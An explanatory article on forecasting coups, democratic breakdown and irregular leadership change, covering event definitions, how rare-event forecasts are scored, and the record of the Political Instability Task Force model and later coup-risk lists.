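# Forecasting coups, democratic breakdown and irregular regime change

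## What is being forecast, and how a forecast is scored

Coups, democratic breakdowns and other irregular changes of rule are rare, but a single one can shape a country's politics for decades. Since the 1990s, governments and scholars have tried to predict where the next one will happen. In one early effort, researchers at the University of Maryland compiled a list of past state failures in 1994 for what is now the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the US Central Intelligence Agency. Academic teams have since built statistical models of coup risk, the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) Institute at the University of Gothenburg has published forecasts of democratic decline, and forecasting platforms have asked crowds about coups. The forecasts are nearly always probabilities, such as a 3% risk of a coup in a given country next year.

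Most users of such forecasts want a warning about a country. An AI system that works for ministers, officers or party organisers might need to answer a harder question, which is whether its help makes a person's or group's hold on power harder to end. This question is about a specific actor and action, so a good record at ranking countries does not show that a system can answer it.

### The events and their definitions

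Forecasters mostly use the definition in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011), which describes a coup as an illegal, overt attempt by the military or other members of the state apparatus to remove the chief executive. Crowds and rebels are not part of the state apparatus, so the protests that led South Korea's Syngman Rhee to resign in 1960 were not a coup. Neither was the overthrow of Uganda's Idi Amin in 1979, because the Tanzanian army carried it out. The 1953 coup in Iran counts despite the CIA's involvement, because Iranians carried it out. The definition excludes plots and rumours, partly because governments invent them to justify repression, but it includes attempts in which nobody dies. An attempt succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, so the Soviet coup of 1991, which deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, is classed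 as a failure.

The criteria for a coup greatly affect which events a dataset includes. Powell and Thyne checked 1,259 alleged coups from 14 earlier lists and rejected 809. Among those rejected, 171 could not be verified as having happened, 167 involved no overt challenge to the leader (mostly plots and rumours), and 153 were rebel fighting that the earlier lists had mistaken for coups. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois, by contrast, also records conspiracies and coups that rebels began. The newest entries are always provisional. Powell and Thyne entered an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, the day it took place, and promised to code the outcome within a week.

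In a self-coup, a lawful leader acts illegally to extend their power or stay in office. Powell and Thyne removed 52 such events from their list because the leader posed the threat rather than faced it. In *Power Grabs from the Top*, Goldsmith (2024) verified 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, using eight international datasets that often conflicted. Goldsmith counts only moves that are sudden as well as illegal, which excludes leaders who take control gradually.

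An irregular leadership change is a leader's loss of office by means that break the state's rules, whoever removes them. The idea comes from the dataset described in *Introducing Archigos* (Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza), which records how the world's political leaders gained and lost power. The term covers coups, popular revolts and assassinations, but not lost elections, term limits or natural deaths. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014) counts 45 cases from March 2001 to March 2014, including two in which only the successor's entry into office broke the rules. Only 16 of the 45 were also successful coups on Powell and Thyne's list. The count excludes the 16 coup attempts that failed in those years, because the leader stayed in office.

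Coups and irregular leadership changes do not always coincide. Romanian Prime Minister Emil Boc resigned in February 2012 after street protests over austerity, which counts as an irregular leadership change even though the army did not act. When Togo's President Gnassingbé Eyadéma died in February 2005, the army installed his son before the lawful successor could return to the country. Powell and Thyne list this as a successful coup, but Archigos records no irregular change.

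Other definitions concern the system of rule rather than the leader. The Task Force uses the category of adverse regime change, which covers abrupt shifts toward authoritarian rule, revolutionary takeovers and collapses of central authority. The main test in *PITF*, the codebook for the Task Force's data (Marshall, Gurr and Harff, 2019), is a fall of six points or more within three years on the Polity index, which runs from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy). A coup, a decree or a referendum can cause such a fall. About a third of the cases involve a collapse of central authority instead. Because the index is reliable only to within two points, analysts review by hand every case that close to the threshold, about 15% of the cases they examine. The Task Force lists Armenia for 1995–96, when its president suspended the most influential opposition party and fraud and intimidation marred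 the elections that followed. There was no coup, and the president stayed in office.

V-Dem's adverse regime transition is a smaller step. V-Dem's *V-Forecast* defines it as a fall from one year to the next on a four-step scale: liberal democracy, electoral democracy, electoral autocracy, closed autocracy. The term covers very different events. The United States fell from liberal to electoral democracy in 2025, according to Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*. The same edition records Guinea-Bissau's fall from electoral to closed autocracy, as Democracy Without Borders noted. Nord and colleagues place 21 countries so near the line between democracy and autocracy that they might belong on the other side. Each year V-Dem also recalculates its scores for all past years, so a transition can enter or leave the record after it was forecast.

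Autocratization is the wider process of substantial decline in a country's democratic qualities, whether or not democracy ends. Autocracies can autocratize too, and a country can do so for years without crossing one of V-Dem's thresholds. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries as autocratizing at the end of 2025.

Entrenchment is a hold on power that elections, courts, rivals or protest can no longer realistically end. It often comes about legally. Freedom House (2026) reports that Djibouti's lawmakers voted in October 2025 to remove the age limit for presidential candidates so that Ismail Omar Guelleh, in office since 1999, could run for a sixth term. The vote was neither a coup nor an irregular leadership change. The political scientist Carolina Plescia, in Rudolphina's *Democracy Report 2026*, argues for acting early against autocratization because damaged institutions make it much harder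 to reverse. But no dataset above has a column for entrenchment, and it is hard to see how one could, because the term is a claim about what cannot happen later, which later events can refute. Beger and colleagues' list for 2011 includes Zine El Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia, Hosni Mubarak of Egypt and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, who had ruled for about 23, 29 and 42 years and whom an observer in 2010 could have called entrenched.

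A forecasting question can also define a coup differently from the dataset it cites. *Will there be a successful coup d’état in Africa* (2025), from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a crowd-forecasting platform, quotes Powell and Thyne but also counts self-coups, which they leave out. It excludes popular uprisings and legal changes that weaken democracy. It counts as a coup the events in Chad in 2021, when the army installed a dead president's son in breach of the constitution. The US government declined to call this a coup, which would have halted its security aid to Chad. A crowd's probability on this question and a model's coup risk therefore cover overlapping but different sets of events, so comparing them directly can mislead.

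### Scoring a forecast of a rare event

If 3 out of 160 countries have a coup in a given year, the base rate, meaning the share of all cases in which the event happens, is just under 2%. This hypothetical rate is realistic. *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability* (Baillie, Howe and colleagues, 2021) reports 109 outbreaks of instability in 5,421 country-years (one country observed for one year), a rate of 2.0%. The coup-forecasting site Predictive Heuristics gives a rate of 1.2% for coup attempts in the 2010s.

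Suppose 3 of 160 countries will have a coup, and a model flags 80% of those 3 (its recall) and 20% of the other 157 (its false-alarm rate). Its list will have about 34 names, of which two or three are right (80% of 3 is 2.4) and about 31 are wrong (20% of 157 is 31.4). Precision, the share of flagged cases in which the event happened, is 7%. It is this low, even though the model's recall is good and its false-alarm rate is modest, because there are about 52 quiet countries for every country with a coup.

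The list is still informative. A flag raises a country's estimated risk of a coup from 1.9% to 7.1%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 0.5%. The odds after a flag equal the odds before it, multiplied by recall and divided by the false-alarm rate. Here that gives 3/157 × 0.8/0.2, or 12 to 157, so a flag from this model quadruples the odds. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 1.5%, with recall unchanged, for a flagged country to have an even chance of a coup.

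Accuracy, the share of all forecasts that turn out correct, hides this. The model is correct for 80% of the countries. Forecasting "no coup" for every country every year is correct for 157 of 160, or 98%, but misses all three coups. Beger and colleagues ran into the same problem with real data. At one setting, their model caught 22 of 44 irregular leadership changes and raised 2,199 false alarms across about 25,700 country-months. Those counts give an accuracy of 91% (their text gives 98.8%), compared with 99.8% for a rule that never predicts a change.

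A model produces probabilities, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a country is flagged. The middle row below shows the model just described, and the other two rows show what it might do with a stricter and a looser threshold.

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Coups flagged (of 3) | Quiet countries flagged (of 157) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 5% | 1.5 | 8 | 16% |
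| Middle | 80% | 20% | 2.4 | 31 | 7% |
| Loose | 95% | 50% | 2.9 | 79 | 4% |

Lowering the threshold for predicting an event reduces misses but increases false alarms. In Beger and colleagues' test period, a threshold of 1% caught 3 of the 11 irregular leadership changes and gave 39 false alarms. A threshold of 0.25% caught 9 and gave 929 false alarms.

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which cannot be determined from the data. If a miss does twenty times as much harm as a false alarm, it makes sense to flag every country whose risk exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. An embassy that only has to review its evacuation plan might use a lower threshold. A donor that would cut off aid to every flagged government should use a much higher one. Beger and colleagues chose their reporting thresholds using an F-score that gives precision and recall equal weight. Equal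 weighting is convenient for comparing models, but it is also a value judgment, and few users of the forecasts would choose exactly that weighting.

Two common measures score the whole ranking, so they don't need a threshold. Suppose the three coup countries come 4th, 15th and 40th on the model's list of 160. AUC-ROC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, is the chance that the model ranks a random event case above a random non-event case. There are 3 × 157 = 471 such pairs, and the coup country ranks higher in 418 of them, so the score is 0.89. Guessing scores 0.5. AUC-PR summarises precision across all levels of recall. On the same list, precision is 1 in 4 at the first coup country, 2 in 15 at the second and 3 in 40 at the third. A standard way to compute AUC-PR is to average these three values, which gives 0.15.

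The same ranking scores 0.89 on AUC-ROC and 0.15 on AUC-PR because the two measure different things. AUC-ROC rises when a ranking places coup countries above the hundred or more that nobody was worried about. AUC-PR reflects how many of the countries near the top of the list have coups, which is why Baillie and colleagues prefer it for rare events. Its weakness is that it is hard to interpret without the event's base rate, which is the score expected from random guessing. That rate is about 0.04 for V-Dem's adverse regime transitions and 0.012 for coup attempts, so a score of 0.10 would be modest for the transitions but strong for coup attempts.

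Neither measure tests whether the probabilities are accurate. Doubling every risk a model assigns would leave its ranking and both scores unchanged. Testing accuracy requires checking calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A single outcome cannot show that an 8% forecast for one country was wrong, because the forecast allows for both a coup and a quiet year. Calibration has to be judged over many such forecasts, of which about 8 in 100 should be followed by a coup. Baillie and colleagues test their models this way, by sorting country-years into groups and comparing the expected number of events with the actual number.

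Calibration is hard to check for rare events because evidence builds up slowly. If ten countries each have an 8% risk every year for a decade, the expected number of events is 8, but chance could easily produce anywhere from 3 to 13. Ten years of records would therefore do little to distinguish a true risk of 8% from one of 5%.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an event counts as 1 and no event as 0. Lower scores are better, and the score rewards both calibration and discrimination. On the RAND question, the crowd's final forecast was a 28% chance of a successful coup somewhere in Africa. An elite army unit took power in Madagascar in October 2025, so the forecast scored 0.72², or 0.52. If no coup had succeeded, it would have scored 0.08. The score's main attraction is that forecasters do best on average by stating the probability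 they believe.

When events are rare, though, even uninformative forecasts get Brier scores that look very good. In the invented year, forecasting zero for every country scores 0.0188, and giving each country the base rate scores 0.0184. The model sorts countries usefully, but if it assigns 7.1% to flagged countries and 0.5% to the rest, it scores 0.0177, only 4% better than the base rate. Treating its flags as certainties would score 0.20, more than ten times the base-rate score. A Brier score is therefore meaningful only when compared with that of a base-rate forecast on the same cases.

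All of these measures overstate how well a model forecasts when its builders compute them on the cases they used to build it. With a few dozen events and hundreds of possible predictors, a model can fit chance patterns in past data and then forecast the next year badly. An out-of-sample test uses only cases that played no part in building the model. Baillie and colleagues complain that many earlier models of instability were never tested this way.

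### Which country, when, and what difference an action makes

A structural model forecasts from slow-moving country traits such as regime type, income or infant mortality. It can identify which countries are at risk but gives little information about when an event will occur, because these traits barely change from one year to the next. To address this, Beger and colleagues designed a model in which one part estimates whether a country is at risk at all and another estimates the timing from faster signals, such as rising protest or conflict inside the government.

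Their results suggest how much harder it is to forecast timing. At a strict threshold, the model raised 81 alarms, of which only 4 fell in the right month, a precision of 4.9%. Another 38 fell within six months of an irregular leadership change, and counting those as hits raises precision to 52%. That figure may be generous, since it would also count alarms raised shortly after the event. Still, the forecasts would be useful to someone who wants a watch list for the next six months, but not to someone who needs to know the month.

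A conditional forecast estimates what will happen if a given action is taken, compared with what will happen if it is not. A donor, an arms exporter or an AI system would need this kind of forecast before helping a particular actor. It differs from the other two kinds because only one of the two outcomes can ever be observed. Suppose that helping a government raises the risk of a self-coup from 8% to 10%. Observing whether a self-coup follows would provide almost no evidence about that 2-point increase. Even a randomised experiment would need roughly 3,200 cases with the help and 3,200 without it to detect such a difference reliably, and there have not been thousands of comparable governments.

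Adjustable inputs do not enable a country-level model to fill the gap. Baillie and colleagues explain each forecast by showing how it would change if, for instance, infant mortality were lower. This describes how the model responds but does not show that a vaccination campaign would prevent a coup, since infant mortality may simply be a proxy for poverty and weak administration. V-Dem similarly warns that its country charts show trends, not causes. A forecast built from national averages also cannot account for who is asking for help, what they intend to do with it, or who could still stop them.

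## The Political Instability Task Force's global model

In 1994 US Vice President Al Gore asked for a study of why states collapse, and the CIA set up a group of independent researchers, the State Failure Task Force, to carry it out. According to the Wilson Center's *ECSP Report 5*, the group's task was to find how states that had failed over the previous 40 years differed from those that had averted a crisis. It counted civil wars, mass killings by governments and adverse regime changes as failures. Its first model, from 1995, used only three predictors: a country's level of democracy, its openness to trade and its infant mortality. The group later became the Political Instability Task Force and aimed to give two years' warning of serious instability. The Council on Foreign Relations attributed the group's low public profile largely to its CIA connection.

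In the first independent evaluation of the model, *Improving Forecasts of State Failure*, King and Zeng (2001) found that the Task Force's probabilities were too large and its claims of performance exaggerated. One error was that the Task Force had not corrected for its sampling. To save work, it had collected data on every failure but on only a random sample of the cases without failure, and a model fitted to such data overstates every country's risk unless researchers correct for the sampling. Harvard IQSS's *State Failure*, a blog post about the evaluation, reports that the Task Force gave Brazil a 72% risk of failure when its model, read correctly, implied 11%, and gave Somalia 45% when the correct figure was 4%. King and Zeng nonetheless judged the Task Force's data on state failure to be the best in existence.

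The Task Force's forecasting models have been in active use since about 2005, according to slides from Parus Analytics, a forecasting consultancy. Much less is public about its recent work. Jack Goldstone, the sociologist who led the work on its best-known model, left in 2012, according to George Mason University's *Political Instability Task Force* page. The Center for Systemic Peace, which produces the Polity index, lost its US government funding on 29 February 2020. By then Michael Ward, a consultant who had also worked on the Task Force's monthly forecasts of irregular leadership changes, had written an algorithm to score countries automatically. The Center points out that checking the algorithm's output would still require new human scores. The public Polity scores and the public list of instability episodes both stop in 2018, so outsiders cannot rerun the Task Force's model on up-to-date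 versions of its data.

### How the 2010 model works

The Task Force made its reputation with a model that Goldstone, Bates and colleagues published in 2010. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* starts with a list of 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003, in countries with more than 500,000 people. Of these, 44 were adverse regime changes, 13 were ethnic wars, 12 were revolutionary wars, and one was a politicide, a government campaign to kill its political opponents. The other 71 were complex episodes, in which events of different types overlapped or followed one another within five years. The list includes the Greek colonels' takeover of 1967, the conflict in Northern Ireland, the fall of France's Fourth Republic in 1958 and the break-up of the Soviet Union.

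The model therefore forecasts something much broader than coups, but it excludes many coups. A coup that replaces one autocrat with another usually does not count, because the country's Polity score barely falls. A country already in an episode also drops out of the forecasts until the episode ends. Goldstone and colleagues date Burma's episode from August 1961 and treat it as ongoing at the end of 2003, so the 1988 coup is not a separate event that the model could have predicted.

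To give two years' warning, the researchers used data from two years before each onset. This ruled out episodes that began before 1955 or within two years of a country's independence, and left 117 usable onsets. They matched each onset with three controls, 351 in total, chosen at random from countries in the same region that were stable at the time. For an African country that became unstable in 1969, for example, they chose three African countries that had been free of instability at least from 1965 to 1971, and compared all four using data for 1967. They drew two more sets of controls to check that the results did not depend on which controls were chosen.

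The matching prevents the model from relying simply on the fact that Africa is less stable than Western Europe. It also makes the sample more clear-cut than reality. A control had to be stable for several years before and after the comparison, so countries just recovering from a crisis or about to enter one could not serve as controls.

The researchers fitted the model by conditional logistic regression, a method common in medicine for comparing patients with similar healthy people. In a group of one onset and three controls, the model gives country *i* this probability of being the one that became unstable:

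exp(β·xᵢ) / [exp(β·x₁) + exp(β·x₂) + exp(β·x₃) + exp(β·x₄)]

Here x stands for a country's traits and β for the weights on them. The fitting procedure finds the weights that make the actual onsets most probable across all the groups. Anything the four countries share, such as their region and the year, cancels out of the fraction. The result is each country's risk relative to the others in its group, not its absolute probability of instability.

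The final model has four predictors, of which regime type is the most important. Goldstone and colleagues divide regimes into five categories according to how a country chooses its chief executive and how freely people can compete for influence. Full autocracies, such as North Korea and Saudi Arabia, have neither real contests for office nor open participation. Partial autocracies, such as Singapore and Jordan, have some of one or the other. Partial democracies choose their leaders in competitive elections, but the elections are not fully fair or participation is not well institutionalised. They split this group into two categories by whether politics is factional, meaning that polarised blocs pursue narrow interests and refuse to compromise. The paper's examples of factional partial democracies are Venezuela in the early 2000s and Thailand before its 2006 coup. The fifth category is full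 democracies.

The other predictors are infant mortality relative to the world average, major civil or ethnic conflict in at least four bordering states, and severe state-led discrimination against a minority. The table gives the odds ratio for each, the factor by which the odds of an onset differ between the two conditions compared when the other predictors are held equal.

| Predictor | Compared with | Odds ratio, all instability (95% interval) | Odds ratio, adverse regime changes only |
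|---|---|---|---|
| Partial democracy with factionalism | Full autocracy | 36.9 (13.5–101) | 157 |
| Partial autocracy | Full autocracy | 6.4 (2.5–16) | 17 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | Full autocracy | 6.2 (2.2–18) | 13 |
| Full democracy | Full autocracy | 2.7 (0.7–10) | 3.5 |
| High infant mortality (75th percentile) | Low (25th percentile) | 6.6 (2.9–15) | 4.6 |
| Conflict in four or more bordering states | Fewer than four | 22.0 (3.4–142) | 1.1 |
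| State-led discrimination | None | 1.9 (1.1–3.5) | 0.6 |

If a full autocracy has a 0.3% risk of an onset, an odds ratio of 37 means that an otherwise identical factional partial democracy has a risk of about 10%. If that democracy were matched with three such autocracies and one of the four countries became unstable, the probability that it was the democracy would be 92% under the model. The estimate is imprecise, though. The data are consistent with odds ratios from 13.5 to 101, and the odds ratio of 157 for adverse regime changes is based on only 49 onsets.

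Using full autocracies as the baseline also makes the odds ratios look larger. A country near the bottom of the Polity index cannot fall another six points, so it can have an adverse regime change only through a revolution or a collapse of central authority. Baillie and colleagues also note that a move towards democracy never counts as adverse. Full democracies are a fairer comparison because their scores can fall that far. Dividing one odds ratio by the other shows that factional partial democracies still have about 14 times the odds of instability that full democracies have, and about 45 times the odds of an adverse regime change, so the definition of the event explains only part of the effect.

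Many variables did not improve the model, including economic growth, inflation, inequality, the share of young people, ethnic diversity and a leader's years in office. Goldstone and colleagues also tried neural networks, which can pick up complicated interactions between predictors, and found them not substantially better, although King and Zeng had reported gains from such methods on the Task Force's earlier data. The Task Force's model identified 82% of the onsets, compared with 71% on the same cases for a well-known model of civil war by the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin, which relies on factors such as income, population and mountainous terrain.

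The model worked slightly better with data from one year before onset, and its accuracy fell only to 75% with data from four years before. This is useful for long-range planning, but it also confirms that, like other structural models, this one gives little information about timing.

### What "over 80% accuracy" means

In the matched samples, the model correctly classified about 80% of the onsets and 82% of the controls. It did better on adverse regime changes alone, with 88% of both. The researchers had set the threshold to make the two kinds of error about equally common. These percentages are a poor guide to how the forecasts would look to a government, because the samples were constructed so that one country in four was about to become unstable. About 59% of the cases the model flagged in these samples were real onsets.

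A more realistic test covered 1,246 country-years worldwide from 1995 to 2004. For each year, the researchers estimated the model's weights from earlier data only, ranked every eligible country by its risk two years ahead, and flagged the top fifth. Because this step required actual probabilities, they switched to ordinary logistic regression and applied the kind of sampling correction King and Zeng had called for.

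| | Onset two years later | No onset |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (top fifth) | 18 | 233 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 992 |

The model flagged 18 of 21 onsets, a recall of 86%. It also flagged 233 of the 1,225 country-years without an onset, a false-alarm rate of 19%. Of its 251 flags, 18 were correct, a precision of 7.2%, or about 13 false alarms for every hit. The base rate was 1.7% (21 of 1,246), so a flag raised a country's estimated risk roughly fourfold, and the absence of a flag lowered it to 0.3%.

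The hits included Armenia in 1995, Niger and Zambia in 1996, Guinea-Bissau and Lesotho in 1998 and Iran in 2004. The ethnic war that began in southern Thailand in 2004 was one of the three misses.

Goldstone and colleagues also report that the model correctly classified 81% of the quiet cases, but this half of the "over 80%" claim is almost no evidence of skill. Almost every country stays quiet, so a forecaster who flags a fifth of all countries will leave about 80% of the quiet ones unflagged, however bad the ranking is. The recall of 86% is better evidence, since a random fifth of countries would have caught only about 4 of the 21 onsets.

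Policymakers did not always get a full explanation of the models' accuracy. The United States Institute of Peace told them that certain models had "a demonstrated accuracy of over 80 percent", and that some people had asked whether such models should replace traditional analysis. It advised combining the two. An official who took the figure to mean that four out of five warnings come true would have overestimated that share by a factor of eleven. The Parus Analytics slides add to the confusion by describing the Task Force's "roughly 80% accuracy" as an AUC, which measures how well a model ranks cases by risk.

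Some of the 233 false alarms can be read as early warnings. Each is a country-year, and the model's predictors change slowly, so it tends to flag the same countries year after year. If a country has been flagged every year since 1998 and becomes unstable in 2003, only one of those flags counts as a hit. The earlier flags were mistakes for someone deciding whether to evacuate an embassy, but not really for someone deciding where to post analysts for the next decade.

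A flag also doesn't identify the kind of event to expect. It may precede a coup, a president's seizure of emergency powers, a rebellion or an ethnic war, and these call for different responses. The same warning could be a reason to strengthen a government's security forces if the government is the target, or to stay well away from them if the government is the threat.

### Why the 87% figure is not a probability

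Goldstone and colleagues also sorted the cases in their matched samples by estimated risk. In the highest tenth, 87% had an onset of instability two years later, while none in the lowest two tenths did. Because matched samples overrepresent onsets, 87% is not the chance that a country in the top tenth will become unstable.

The 87% share is not a real-world probability, because the researchers set the proportion of onsets in the sample themselves. With three controls for each onset, the odds of instability in the sample were 1 to 3. In the world test they were 21 to 1,225, or about 1 to 58. Converting a sample probability into a real one therefore requires dividing the odds by roughly 19. An 87% share is equivalent to odds of about 6.7 to 1, which become about 0.34 to 1 after the correction, a probability of 26%. This figure is approximate because the controls were matched by region and year.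 Essentially the same correction cut Brazil's risk from 72% to 11% in the critique of the Task Force's early forecasts.

Even 26% is too high for the top tenth of the world's countries, because the top tenth of the sample is a more select group. A quarter of the sample consisted of onsets, most of them with high scores, so a case needed a very high score to reach the top. The world test gives the real rates directly:

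| Position in the world ranking, 1995–2004 | Country-years (approx.) | Onsets | Share with an onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 125 | 14 | 11% |
| Second tenth | 126 | 4 | 3% |
| All others | 995 | 3 | 0.3% |

So a country in the highest tenth had about an 11% chance of an onset in the target year, more than six times the base rate. This fits with Goldstone and colleagues' estimate, in the same paper, that almost half of the countries entering the highest tenth become unstable within five years, and nearly 70% within ten. At a constant risk of 11% a year, 44% would become unstable within five years and 69% within ten.

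### Does factionalism measure violence?

The model depends heavily on factionalism, which coders have to judge from events. Vreeland (2008), in *The Effect of Political Regime on Civil War*, objected that this makes some of the findings circular. Earlier researchers had found that countries in the middle of the Polity index were more prone to civil war than either democracies or dictatorships. But under the index's guidelines, factional competition was "intense, hostile, and frequently violent", and in extreme cases could take the form of civil war. When Vreeland removed the affected components from the index, the relationship between middling regimes and civil war disappeared. He concluded that researchers had mostly found, unsurprisingly, that political violence goes together with civil war.

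In reply, Goldstone and colleagues tested whether factionalism predicts instability only because it stands in for existing violence. If it does, adding direct measures of violence and protest to the model should weaken factionalism's effect. When they added such measures, neither the odds ratios for regime type nor the model's overall accuracy changed significantly. They concluded that the category captures a relationship among political elites, namely polarised politics within half-democratic institutions.

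The reply answers only the simplest version of the objection, because counts of riots and deaths may miss the low-level intimidation that leads a coder to call a country factional. Hindsight may also bias the scores, since coders who score past decades know which countries later fell apart and may find it easier to see factions in those. Adding measures of violence to the model cannot correct for that.

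The objection that factionalism may be partly an early stage of the conflict is much more serious for policy than for forecasting. Baillie and colleagues note that for forecasting it is enough that the coders score a country before the event. Factionalism can be a useful warning even if it is part of the conflict. Goldstone and colleagues found it hopeful that the strongest predictor was a country's institutions, which policy can sometimes change, unlike its terrain. They recommended policies that discourage factionalism when a country opens up its politics, but a new electoral law might do little about factionalism if the conflict is already developing.

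The United States shows how much the result can depend on the coders. In 2016 the Center for Systemic Peace changed its coding of American political competition to factional, which, it says, put the country at high risk of instability under the Task Force's model. The Center now records an adverse regime change, citing the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on presidential immunity. It codes executive authority as unlimited from January 2025 and has cut the country's score from +8 to 0. The model gave an early and correct warning by the Center's coding, but the Center coded both the predictor and the outcome, and V-Dem still classed the United States as an electoral democracy at the end of 2025. The Center also lists a successful coup on 20 January 2025, the day an elected president took office. This would not be a coup under Powell and Thyne's definition.

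The warning was also an extrapolation. Baillie and colleagues found no rich factional democracies in their data, and they caution against trusting a model's predictions for combinations of traits absent from the cases it was fitted to. The Task Force's odds ratio for factionalism is estimated mostly from much poorer countries.

### The model after 2004

The strongest evidence against the model is its later record. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, applied it to other periods and found that its predictive power varied greatly over time, peaking in 1995–2004, the decade Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test. From 2005 to 2014, the model correctly predicted only 6 of 17 onsets, or 35%.

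Both decades contain few events, but chance probably doesn't explain the whole drop. If the true recall had been the same in both decades, a gap as large as that between 18 of 21 and 6 of 17 would arise only about twice in a thousand. The size of the decline is much less certain, since 6 of 17 is compatible with a true recall of anywhere from about 15% to 60%. The model may even have had no skill in the later decade, since a random fifth of the world's countries would include 3 or 4 of the 17 onsets on average, and 6 or more about one time in ten.

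Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings of 2011 do not account for the decline on their own. The uprisings struck autocracies, which the model rates as fairly safe, and few other forecasters predicted them. A simple calculation supports the finding. The uprisings seriously destabilized about half a dozen countries: Tunisia, Egypt, Libya, Syria, Yemen and Bahrain. Even if all six were among the model's 11 misses, leaving them out would raise its recall only to 6 of 11, or 55%. Getting back to 86% would require leaving out 10 of the 11 misses.

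Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time. As evidence, they show that the model's predictive power also varied before 2005, within the period its builders had used to develop it. They found similar problems in two other forecasting efforts, one on nonviolent uprisings and one on armed conflict, so the problem is not limited to the Task Force's choice of predictors. If they are right, adding more past cases would not solve it, because the older cases would reflect different causes of instability.

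The way the model was selected probably contributed too. The researchers chose the four predictors and the five categories of regime after trying many alternatives on data that ran to 2003, which already contained 17 of the 21 onsets in the 1995–2004 test. For those 17, the test was out-of-sample only in that the weights for each year came from earlier data. An analyst in 1994 could not have had this model, because nobody yet knew which predictors would work best in the following decade. The four new onsets were Guinea in 2000 and Iran, Thailand and Yemen in 2004. The model caught three of them, which is encouraging, but four cases are far too few to establish a recall of 86%.

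Selection and changing causes are hard to tell apart with 17 events. Selection alone would explain why the model did worse on new data, but not easily why it did worse on the older data too. Changing causes would explain both, but not why the peak fell in the test decade. Missing data are a less likely explanation because the discrimination measure, which has not been updated since 2009, was the weakest of the four predictors.

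Whichever explanation is right, the 86% recall describes one favourable decade, and nobody could have known in 2005 that recall would be so much lower in the next.

### A forecasting tournament and simpler models

The Task Force held a tournament to compare statistical techniques for forecasting different kinds of political change. Jay Ulfelder, a political scientist and co-author of the 2010 model, summarized the results in The Monkey Cage's *Forecasting Political Instability* (2012). He reported that most of the techniques produced similar forecasts when participants had the same data and theory to work with, though knowledge of the subject and the data did improve accuracy. The participants' models were generally good at separating high-risk from low-risk countries, but "none was very precise". The 2010 model also ranked countries well, but most of its individual warnings were wrong. This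 suggests that the rarity of the events and the information available limited accuracy more than the choice of regression over some newer method.

Kennedy (2015), in *Making useful conflict predictions*, also compared the Task Force's approach with machine learning methods, and pointed out that rare events make it hard both to estimate a model and to choose a threshold for warnings. A better algorithm can help only with estimating the model.

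In 2021, Baillie and colleagues instead made the model simpler. They wanted forecasts that an official could understand and that anyone could reproduce from public, regularly updated data, which ruled out the discrimination measure. They started with a large set of candidate predictors and tested each one alone 200 times, on random selections of years between 1975 and 1999. They kept the best, tested each remaining candidate alongside it, and kept adding predictors this way until another no longer gave a statistically significant improvement. This gave them three predictors: the Task Force's regime categories, infant mortality and years since the last instability.

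The gains from adding predictors shrank quickly. For forecasts one year ahead, regime type alone had an AUC-PR of 0.055. Adding infant mortality raised it to 0.093, and adding years of stability raised it to 0.108. On data from 2000–2015, which was not used to build the model, the score fell to 0.078, about four times the 2% base rate. The two-year version scored slightly higher, at 0.084, but an onset is also more likely within two years than within one, so the higher score does not indicate greater skill.

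Baillie and colleagues take the results for 2000–2015 as evidence that their models are not overfitted, since the scores fell within the range they had expected. But that range was very wide. For the one-year model it ran from 0.04 to 0.18, so the score could have dropped by more than half and stayed within it. They did find a drop in performance, as did the reassessment of the Task Force's model, but theirs was milder. The probabilities also tended to be too high for the riskiest countries, perhaps because instability has become less common since the 1960s.

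Using more predictors did not improve the forecasts. Baillie and colleagues built a rival model with lasso regression, which chooses predictors automatically, and it used 11 on average. On the same test years, it scored 0.038 for one-year forecasts, half the three-predictor model's score, and matched that model for two-year forecasts. It also picked a different set of predictors on each run, as one would expect if it were fitting chance patterns.

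Because the models are simple, an analyst can see why a country is rated as risky. The two-year model gave the Central African Republic a 30% risk in 2002, with a margin from 20% to 43%, and a coup followed in March 2003. If the country had been a full democracy with the same infant mortality and years of stability, the estimate would have been 3%. Ivory Coast's estimated risk in 2000, two years before its civil war, was 10%, mainly because of infant mortality. It would have been 31% if the country had been a factional democracy. An analyst can use these comparisons to decide which judgment about a country to check first, but not to predict what a change in its institutions would do.

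In *A Probabilistic Measure of State Fragility*, Margalef (2026) used machine learning to estimate the probability of state failure in 160 countries, and again found that political and institutional factors were the main predictors. However, Margalef's definition of failure includes weak institutions, so some of the agreement with earlier work may come from the definition itself, much as Vreeland suspected of factionalism.

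## Statistical forecasts of coups and irregular leadership changes

From 2012 to 2015, Jay Ulfelder, who co-authored the Task Force's 2010 model, published a yearly list on his blog ranking the world's countries by their risk of a coup. The lists were easier to check than the Task Force's forecasts because they covered only one kind of event and were public before most of the year's coups took place.

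The 2012 list made the project known. Soldiers seized power in Mali in March and in Guinea-Bissau in April, and both countries were in Ulfelder's top ten, as the blog post *Madagascar in the Top 5!... in 2013 Coup Risk Estimates* (2013) noted. The Christian Science Monitor asked him whether two African coups in two months were a sign of worse to come, and reported that there was little to worry about so far. Ten names drawn at random from 160 countries would include both Mali and Guinea-Bissau about once in 280 draws, so the list was informative, although its precision was only 20% (two of the ten countries).

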